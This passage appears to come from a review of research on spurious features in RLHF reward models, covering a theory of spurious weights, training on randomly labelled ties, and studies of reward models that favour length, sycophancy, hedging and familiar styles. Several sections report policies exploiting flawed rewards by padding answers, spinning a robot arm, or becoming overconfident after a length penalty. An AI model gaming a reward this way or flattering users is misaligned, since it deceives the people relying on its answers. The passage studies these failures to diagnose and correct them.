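Here, the correlation between length and accuracy lowers the weight on length, although the term "leakage" suggests it would always raise it. If preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones on average, the weight would be −0.1875 and the model would penalise long answers. Preferred answers would then be more accurate without being longer, even though accuracy and length usually rise together, so subtracting some credit for length would help to predict the labels. A negative weight is still a reliance on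 a spurious feature, and it would fail under a different shift.

By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either mean bias or correlation is present. Exceptions occur only on a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn means and correlations would almost never produce one. The example has such an exception at m_length = 0.06, where 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0, so the weight on length is exactly zero and the weight on accuracy is 0.20.

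### Why the exception matters

An average length difference of exactly 0.06 looks like a coincidence, but it is what ideal annotators would produce. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a weight of 0.20 on accuracy and none on length. For small weights, the model implies

m = ½ S · (annotators' weights) = (0.10, 0.06).

The labels make m depend on S. Preferred answers are longer only to the extent that length correlates with accuracy, and multiplying by S⁻¹ removes exactly the effect of that correlation.

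The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network's inputs include every feature the annotators use, fitting the loss is a correctly specified logistic regression. This regression is consistent, so its weights approach the annotators' weights as the number of pairs grows. If annotators give length no weight, the fitted weight on length goes to zero, even if length and accuracy are strongly correlated.

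Moya and colleagues assume that preferences depend only on the intended features. But their proof does not require the Bradley-Terry model, and it treats m and S as free quantities, so it does not use the link between them. The theorem is correct as stated, but it does not show that ordinary preference training must put weight on spurious features. Whether it does depends on how real training departs from the ideal case.

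### What brings the spurious weight back

The next table applies the same formula to several departures, with β = 1. In every row except the second, the annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.20 and length a weight of 0.

| Situation | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal case | 0.200 | 0 |
| Annotators give length a weight of 0.0625 | 0.163 | 0.063 |
| Half the variation in the network's measure of accuracy is noise | 0.078 | 0.073 |
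| Network cannot detect accuracy | none | 0.120 |
| Training stops early | 0.121 | 0.047 |

When annotators are swayed by length, the network copies that preference correctly, so the fault is in the labels. This is the case in the original example, where m_length was 0.08.

Noise in the network's measure of accuracy is more harmful. The annotators in the third row ignore length, yet the network gives length almost as much weight as accuracy, because length helps predict the part of true accuracy that the noisy measure misses. More pairs would not help, but a pretrained model that represents accuracy more clearly would. Extractability therefore matters even for a network trained to convergence on unlimited data.

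Early stopping matters for the same reason that spectral bias does. S has an eigenvalue of 1.6 for the direction in which accuracy and length rise together and 0.4 for the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so training learns to reward "long and accurate" four times as fast as it learns to separate the two. In the ideal case, the weight on length first climbs to 0.047. Falling to a tenth of that peak takes more than six times as many training steps as reaching the peak.

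In one simulation, Moya and colleagues generated labels from the intended features alone. The spurious weights overshot the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to scores that had grown too large for the approximation, though slow convergence would produce much the same result.

Perfectly reliable annotators cause a subtler problem, because the Bradley-Terry model with finite weights assumes some randomness in their choices. In the running example, where the annotator never errs and the more accurate answer is longer in 90% of pairs, gradient descent raises the weight on accuracy without limit, but more and more slowly. The weight on length settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.1 points. Accuracy decides every pair whose answers differ in accuracy, but between two equally accurate answers, the longer one always scores 1.1 points higher.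 A policy trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers.

### Tests on a small network and a language model

Moya and colleagues tested whether the problem persists when a network has to find the features itself. They gave each simulated response a hidden quality and generated labels from it with the Bradley-Terry model. The intended features measured quality with a noise level of 1.0, while the spurious features included a single number that tracked quality with a noise level of only 0.15. A fixed random network scrambled all the features together before the reward model received them.

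They then tested the trained models on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the wrong choice. Accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

This supports the claim that more data from the same distribution does not remove the reliance. But the experiment's design included one of the departures in the table, a shortcut that measured quality more precisely than the intended features did. Even an ideal learner would therefore have relied on the shortcut to predict the labels. The experiment does not show what happens when a network can observe the intended features clearly.

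In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance from the user's destination, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the seven details were unrelated to value, and 64% when their relation to value was reversed.

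The language model kept more of the intended rule than the small network did, since 64% is still above chance. The labels in this task followed true value without error, so swayed annotators cannot explain the drop. Training for only a single pass through the data might explain it, and so might a poor internal representation of value. Moya and colleagues did not vary the number of ordinary pairs in this task, so the experiment does not show whether further training would have closed the gap.

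### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the loss function unchanged. A developer adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, to the training data and randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred.

When two responses are equally good, random labels penalise any difference in their scores. If a model scores one response two points above the other, the loss averages 1.13 over the two possible labels, compared with 0.69 when the scores are equal. Training therefore shrinks the gap, and because the responses do not differ in the intended features, it can do this only by reducing the weight on features in which they do differ.

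In the equations, balanced labels make the average difference across ties zero, so ties add nothing to m. They add to S only in the entries for spurious features. The loss then curves more steeply as a spurious weight moves away from zero, much as if the developer had added a penalty on that weight alone. With k ties for each ordinary pair, and a length difference of 1 in each tie, the weight on length in the original example becomes

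2 × (0.08 − 0.6 × 0.10) / (1 + k − 0.36).

With half as many ties as ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.0625 to about 0.035. The weight on accuracy rises from 0.1625 to 0.179, because less of what accuracy predicts is attributed to length. As k grows, the weights approach 0 and 0.20. With one spurious feature, exact ties always shrink its weight. With several, Moya and colleagues' proof needs an extra stability condition, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the pull towards spurious features while adding curvature.

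This works only if a coin toss decides each tie. If annotators picked the winners instead and chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the ties would have an average length difference of 0.2. The weight on length would then rise to 0.21, more than three times its value without ties.

Counterexamples also reduce the weight on length, but too many of them can push it below zero, whereas balanced ties pull it towards zero from either side. Counterexamples require the developer to know which feature to oppose, while ties act on any spurious feature that differs between the two responses, including ones nobody has thought of.

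In the small-network experiment, replacing a quarter of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%, but made little difference when the training set was small. The next table gives the results for the hotel task, where ties made up 30% of the training pairs. In the "high-contrast" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least. In the "low-contrast" ties, the details followed the hotels' nearly equal values.

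| Training data | Similar pairs | Details unrelated to value | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties gave the better result, which suggests that the gain does not come only from training on more pairs. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up half, so the first ties added helped most.

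### Who decides that two answers are equal

Moya and colleagues knew the true value of every hotel because they had written the formula for it. With real responses, someone has to judge that two are equally good, and if developers could measure quality reliably, they would need a reward model less.

Moya and colleagues reply that ties need not be exact, as long as the two responses differ much less in quality than in spurious features. In a linear simulation with small quality differences between the "tied" responses, the spurious weights still fell sharply and the intended weights moved closer to their ideal values. The ties in the network and hotel experiments were approximate too. Developers can also make ties without comparing finished answers, by padding or reformatting an answer while preserving its content. They leave open how large a mismatch the method tolerates.

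Training on ties handles random misjudgements well, but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge is swayed by length, and calls two answers equal when one is longer and the other slightly more accurate. Training pushes their scores together, which requires length to keep a positive weight. The reward model would then learn to trade accuracy for length at the same rate as the judge. Ties approved after careful checking can reduce the weight on features that impress a hurried annotator, but not on features that also mislead the checker.

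### Choosing which ties to use

Ties cost effort to make and check, and they are not equally useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated how much each tie should reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. For a tie with feature difference d, on which the current model has a score gap g, the gradient averaged over both labels is

(β/2) · tanh(g/2) · d.

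The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1. A tie with a gap of 2 points therefore pushes the weights about 7.6 times as hard as one with the same d and a gap of 0.2, and a tie that the model already scores equally doesn't push them at all. The full effect also depends on how the other weights readjust, so a few ties can increase reliance on the spurious feature. In linear models, the predicted effects of single ties differed from the measured ones by about 4%.

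The full calculation requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of the spurious reliance, which both take a lot of compute for a large network. A rule that takes less compute is to train a model on ordinary pairs, use it to score every candidate tie, keep the ties with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores, and then retrain. Moya and colleagues prove that this rule is the best on average among those that use only the gaps, if the spurious differences between tied responses are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data.

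They tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B with 2,000 candidate ties per task. One task was a new version of the hotel problem, in which ordinary training gave only 30.5% accuracy when the correlations were reversed. Adding 500 ties picked at random raised accuracy to 74.6%, and adding the 500 ties with the largest gaps raised it to 92.1%. In the other task, safe answers were always preferred and usually contained more of a particular emoji. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. Accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with the 500 that had the largest gaps.

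Accuracy under reversal could also rise because a model has learned the opposite shortcut, such as preferring older hotels. To check for this, Moya and colleagues also tested the hotel models on pairs in which the spurious details carried no information. Accuracy was again higher with the selected ties, at 92.9% against 85.7% with random ones. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, the selected ties also did better on reversed hotel pairs, at 62.6% against 27.2%.

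The ties also worked better when the team used all 2,000 from the start of training, which brought accuracy on reversed hotel pairs to 95.3%. When the team introduced ties to a model already trained on ordinary pairs, accuracy was 80.2%, and the average squared score gap between equally good hotels was no smaller than before.

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy on the original distribution, because the feature helped predict the labels there. With the full set of ties, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on ordinary emoji pairs but did not fall on the hotel task. A developer who judges reward models only by held-out accuracy would therefore have rejected the more robust emoji model.

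The researchers made all these ties by editing an attribute they already knew to be spurious, so the responses were equal by construction. Moya and colleagues note that the theory does not cover ties made by pairing answers written for other prompts, which can be made without knowing the spurious attribute but usually differ in content. Human-judged ties would pose another problem for the rule of picking the pairs with the largest score gaps. A large gap can mean that the model relies on something spurious, or that it has detected a real difference that the judge missed. The rule would select both kinds of pair, and training on the second kind would teach the model to ignore differences in quality.

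## What trained reward models reward in practice

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this mainly to the reward model, whereas researchers had long treated it as a side effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper used three sets of preference pairs: human judgements of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

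*A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and calculating the gain within each bin. The average WebGPT reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. That figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, length accounted for about 85% of the gain. With the standard penalty, it accounted for 73% on the dialogue data and 47% on the technical questions.

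Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy without the learned reward model, rewarding answers only for approaching a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred this policy's WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. On the dialogue data, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogue data. Those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from simply repeating itself and pushed it towards more descriptive answers.

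In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found worse failures with simulated robots. They used a known reward formula to label 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, trained small networks on the labels, and trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
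|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one at the mouth. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

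*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the earlier workshop version of the paper by Tien, He and colleagues, reported that the learned rewards were not robust to increases in model capacity. The full paper claims only that more capacity does not necessarily produce a better policy.

### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so a correlation between length and reward does not show that the reward model responds to length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared versions of the same answer. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each pair, any traces it left would not favour either one.

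The five features were length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the team compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs.

On average, the reward models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. The rate was about 90% for structure, about 60% for length and vagueness, and 48% for jargon. People chose the longer version only 34% of the time and the one with more jargon 21% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices on these rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked the features overall, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which favoured them.

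Structure and sycophancy were exceptions to these averages. People liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, and they chose the sycophantic version more often. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the sycophantic version in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

The human benchmark is rough. The three judges often disagreed, especially on length, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expert knowledge.

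### Five biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them newer. The developer Skywork trained three of these in the same way on different base models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth on Llama. The fifth, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, was built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

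For the length test, the team collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. A language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the results for the expanded solutions after a correction explained in the next part.

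| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Expanded correct solution | Expanded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The OpenAssistant model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and it looked accurate on the expanded solutions only because it scored longer text higher. The four newer models penalised the extra length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

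The penalty does not apply to all kinds of text. When the newer models scored 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended prompts, three of the four gave slightly higher rewards to longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13. The Allen Institute's model gave them slightly lower rewards, with a correlation of −0.06. Padding may also harm a finished calculation in ways that extra length does not harm an essay, though that would not justify preferring a wrong answer.

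Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for the OpenAssistant model to 31 for the small Qwen-based one. The four newer models scored the direct version of a correct mathematics answer higher than the hedged version more than 99% of the time, whether or not they could pick out the correct answer.

The reward models were also sensitive to the order in which a prompt listed the possible answers. The OpenAssistant model favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. For the Llama-based Skywork model, moving the correct answer from first to last place in a sentence changed accuracy by 24 points on mathematics but made no difference on BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning tasks.

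A test for sycophancy added a user's suggestion to questions that the reward models had answered correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models endorsed it in 24% to 63% of cases. The larger Qwen-based model had the lowest rate, while the Allen Institute's model, at 58%, was close to the OpenAssistant model, which had the highest. The OpenAssistant model endorsed correct suggestions no more often than wrong ones (60% against 63%), so the user's opinion seems to have overridden its ability to pick the correct answer.

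In the test of writing style, all five reward models gave higher scores to text especially typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Inheritance from a base model can't fully explain this, because three of the five were not built on Qwen. The responses also differed in quality, so some of the correlation may reflect better answers rather than a familiar style.

### Removing one direction

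The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal state just before the final layer turns it into a score. This state is a long list of numbers, h, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fein and colleagues collected states for two groups of responses that differ in one feature, such as expanded and concise solutions to the same problems. The direction from one group's average to the other's, scaled to length 1, is

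p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it) / (length of that difference).

They then removed the part of every state that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the new score is

r_new = r − (p · h)(w · p).

Suppose an expanded solution lies 4 units further along p than the concise one, and w · p is −0.5. The expanded solution then loses 2 points for verbosity, and the projection removes this penalty. If the final layer is linear, the projection makes the two groups' average scores exactly equal on the examples used to find p, because their average activations differ only along p.

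The method needs no retraining, and for hedging it cut the average loss of accuracy to about zero. After the correction, the models mostly scored the direct version higher on questions they ranked correctly and the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. They apparently already contained some information about their own reliability, which a general preference for directness had hidden. On length, the correction restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models but did little for the Llama-based Skywork one. Its effects on position were mixed. Together, the corrections lowered average accuracy by less than one point on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models rank responses correctly.

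The method did not cleanly remove sycophancy. On BigBench, projection reduced the larger Qwen-based model's endorsement of wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, projection also reduced its acceptance of *correct* suggestions, from 57% to 17%. The direction represents agreement with the user, which is useful when the user is right.

A second test supports this explanation. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of internal states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. When the groups were expanded and concise solutions, the first classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 and the second 0.51 to 0.77. When the groups were agreement with right suggestions and agreement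 with wrong ones, even the first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77. The two kinds of agreement barely differ in the reward models' internal states, so a linear correction can do little.

They also class sensitivity to writing style as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. Removing one direction lowered its scores from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which looks more like the pattern for length than the one for sycophancy.

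A single direction captures most of each of the three features: length, hedging and position. This fits the simplicity account, since a model can detect all three from the surface of a text. The projection also shows that the reward models *use* these directions, which a probe alone could not show. But it shows only how a finished model stores a preference, not how the model acquired it.

### What reward models memorise

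To study how preferences form, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 25 times on each of two datasets, using a different subset of the data each time. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,400 people, who compared responses from 21 language models. COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and both responses in each pair come from the same model.

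Each pair was part of the training data in 20 runs and absent in five. The memorisation of a pair is

(average probability of the recorded choice in the 20 runs) − (average probability in the other five).

If a reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90% when trained on the pair and 40% when trained without it, the pair has a memorisation score of 0.5. To estimate which features were associated with memorisation, the researchers labelled every response for 84 features, including complexity, politeness and emotion, and trained a small network to predict the scores from these features and from information about the users and models.

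The reward models became most confident about training pairs in which the user had strongly preferred one response, without doing much better on similar pairs they had not seen. A good reward model had been expected to learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise the difficult ones. On PRISM, the pattern arose partly because the training loss took the strength of the user's preference into account. But the COMMUNITY reward models showed the same pattern without direct access to that information.

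The reward models also learned quirks of how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation after preference strength was which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured the styles of some language models and memorised the cases in which a user had rejected a response from one of them. On COMMUNITY, an important predictor was whether the user had at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

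On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to favour the longer, more complex or more compliant response. When users preferred the other response, the models could fit that choice only by memorising it. The most memorised PRISM pairs often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The models also memorised pairs in which the user preferred a refusal, while generalising easily to compliant answers.

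This closely resembles the experiment in which Shah and colleagues' networks kept a simple rule that was right 95% of the time and memorised most of the exceptions. That combination is bad for policy training because the policy writes new responses. The memorised exceptions rarely apply to these, so the general rule determines the reward.

Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations, not causes. The scores are noisy because only five runs excluded each pair, and the features explained just 33% to 39% of the variation in scores. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

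### Training method, annotators or data

A reward model may favour long answers because the annotators preferred length itself or something that accompanied it. Training may also have given length more weight than the labels justified, because length is easy to detect. Only that extra weight would be evidence of simplicity bias. The theory of spurious weights shows how these causes can combine, since a network that measures quality poorly will rely on length even when the annotators ignore it.

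Annotators did not cause the failures in the robot experiments, because a formula supplied the labels. The feeding failure still came largely from the data, which contained few movements behind the person's head. The scratching task is a much better test of whether a reward model fails because the intended feature is hard to learn. Tien and colleagues gave the network more comparisons and more capacity, removed irrelevant inputs and made sure it received all the information that determined the true reward, but the resulting policies still failed. Performance improved drastically once they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion. The network could in principle have computed this from its existing inputs, so the new input mainly made the intended rule easier to learn. These were small networks trained from scratch, though, and a pretrained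 language model might already represent the equivalent feature.

In Singhal and colleagues' data, the reward models' bias towards length did not rise with the labels' skew towards longer responses. Always choosing the longer response would match 56% of the WebGPT labels, 60% of the technical ones and 63% of the dialogue ones. The correlation between reward and length was highest on WebGPT, at 0.72, compared with 0.55 on the technical data and 0.67 on the dialogue data. The WebGPT reward model ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, which suggests that it could learn little else from the data.

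To test the role of the data, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until preferred responses were longer as often as they were shorter. The correlation between length and reward vanished on WebGPT and the technical questions, so the bias there depended on skew in the labels. But accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On the dialogue data, the correlation remained at 0.62. That could be simplicity bias, or longer dialogue answers may have been more helpful, and a correlation across ordinary answers cannot separate these explanations.

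They also tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, meaning that the model gave both responses similar scores. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, whether it was right or wrong. The models seem to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, as simplicity bias would predict.

Bharadwaj and colleagues could separate more of the causes because they had people judge the same rewritten pairs and also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. The causes differ by feature. For structure, the annotators' taste is a sufficient explanation. When only one of two training responses was structured, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time, and the people in the experiment liked structure too.

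The reward models seem to have favored jargon more than the people in the experiment did because of their training labels. In comparisons between a response with jargon and one without, the response with jargon won 54% of the time in the training data. The reward models chose it 48% of the time, and the people in the experiment chose it only 21% of the time. Since the reward models were closer to their training labels than to these people, the difference can be explained without assuming that training exaggerated a preference in the labels.

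Length and vagueness are the best candidates for simplicity bias. Both had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judges' choices, but the reward models chose the longer or vaguer version about 60% of the time. Training or the pretrained model must have contributed something that these simple correlations do not capture, though the study cannot separate the two. After fine-tuning on 1,000 new pairs in which the rejected response had been made vaguer, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often.

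Fein and colleagues did not compare the biases with the training labels, so they cannot tell whether the biases came from annotators' tastes or from skewed data. Their three Skywork models allow a comparison of base models under the same training procedure. The small Qwen-based model endorsed 43% of wrong suggestions and the large one 24%, which suggests that the base model's size or knowledge partly causes this bias. However, each model was tested only on questions it could answer, so the two sets of questions differed.

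Length was no harder to detect for the newer reward models than for the old one, but the newer models penalised it in the mathematics test. Simplicity bias may explain why length gets a lot of weight, but the labels determine whether that weight is positive or negative.

Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment separates what reward models generalise from what they memorise, but it does not distinguish between possible reasons for a general preference. The users may have liked long answers themselves, and the language models that the reward models scored highest were also popular with people.

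Models do not always learn the biases in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched text-classification data for suspicious patterns, then removed each pattern from a text to see whether a classifier's prediction changed. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six. On a sentiment task, the classifiers relied on none of the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava also used this search to find spurious correlations in RewardBench 2's preference data, but they did not test whether any reward model relies on them.

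### What reward models get right

RewardBench 2 mostly asks a reward model to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the Llama-based Skywork model scored 89.4%, the larger Qwen-based one 85.4%, the Allen Institute's 79.8%, the small Qwen-based one 69.8% and the OpenAssistant model 26.4%. When picking one of 64 solutions to each of 807 mathematics problems, the newer models chose a correct one 66% to 72% of the time, compared with 33% for the OpenAssistant model. Length and tone alone are very unlikely to explain the newer models' results.

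Preference training can also shift weight from style to substance. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an OpenAssistant reward model before and after additional training on 160,800 pairs that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the other features stayed the same. Before this training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points below a harmful one, and afterwards 2.09 points above. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

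The trained model still ranked 26% of those pairs against the human label. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions had agreed with the label, but on only 34% of those where both had disagreed with it. So some of the labels were probably wrong or debatable, although two language models can also share a misconception.

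A reward model can score high on a benchmark and still be severely biased. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Skywork model that scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 ranked a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

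## What happens when one bias is removed

Developers usually correct a reward model's biases one at a time, often after noticing them in a trained policy. If rewarding length was the easiest rule to learn, blocking that rule could lead the model to reward accuracy, or to reward the next easiest shortcut, such as a confident tone.

Shah and colleagues' networks did learn the harder five-slab features when the data lacked the linear one. But their data had no features of intermediate difficulty, and preference data usually have some. In the running example, suppose that "prefer confident" takes 80 bits to describe and matches 84% of the labels. With 1,300 pairs, "prefer long" has the shortest total description, at 809 bits. If a developer makes length unusable and retrains, the model learns the accuracy rule, which has a total of 872 bits, compared with 905 for the confidence rule. With 1,000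 pairs, the same correction produces the confidence rule, which has a total of 714 bits, compared with 786 for the accuracy rule.

Many corrections edit a finished reward model's scores without retraining it. The model therefore doesn't learn a better rule, and the policy can exploit whatever biases remain. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for corrections that reduce one bias but push policy training toward exploiting another. Li and colleagues described a similar problem in image classifiers in 2023, where suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

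### Why a fixed test set misses it

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses. A simple length correction fits the reward on that set as a weighted sum of features, then subtracts the length term. This leaves the corrected reward with no weight on length in that set, so the correction always passes the check. The policy then moves to responses unlike those in the set, which the check does not cover.

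Lamparth and colleagues therefore compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. If no other spurious feature changed, the correction is a success when the true reward rose, an overcorrection when it fell, and has no effect when it stayed the same. If another spurious feature did change, the result is mixed when the true reward rose and a substitution when it did not.

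Their proof that a fixed set cannot separate these outcomes uses a simple model with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone. The original reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. If the starting model's features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the best policy under the KL penalty has average features

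Σc / β,

where c lists the reward's weights on the features. Rewarding length thus also brings in whatever the starting model tends to produce along with length. Removing a weight of 1 from length changes average confidence by −Σ(length, confidence)/β and average accuracy by −Σ(length, accuracy)/β. With β = 1 and variances of 1, five starting models give five outcomes.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
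|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

All five cases use the same test set, with the same original scores, corrected scores and true rewards for its responses. Ranking accuracy, correlations and every other statistic computed from the set are therefore identical. Only the starting model differs, and the test set contains no information about it.

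In the proof, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, so confidence falls in the case labelled substitution. The definition of substitution includes a change in either direction, which stretches the word's usual meaning. The argument works equally well with the sign of the correlation reversed, as in the table.

The proof also requires a test set that differs from the starting model's own responses. If they match and β is known, a developer can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each response by exp(score/β). But at β = 1, a response that scores 5 points above another counts about 148 times as much, so a few responses would dominate the estimate. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely produces.

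The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it does not show that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark and policy quality was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Fixed test sets therefore help predict policy quality on average, but they are far from enough to certify a particular correction.

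### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against the newer Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

At λ = 8, a policy lost 4 points for fifty extra tokens. Four policies with different random seeds were trained for 600 steps at each of three penalties. They were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the policies answered in their own words and stated how confident they were.

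| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. The size of these changes is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 41% accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

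Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already score hedged answers lower, so greater confidence is an easy way to regain reward. The harm is clear, but the evidence that training pressure moved to confidence is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The team did not measure whether reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. If the rise in confidence was incidental, overcorrection would be a better label. It is also unclear why pressure to shorten chat responses would make a policy worse at answering trivia questions.

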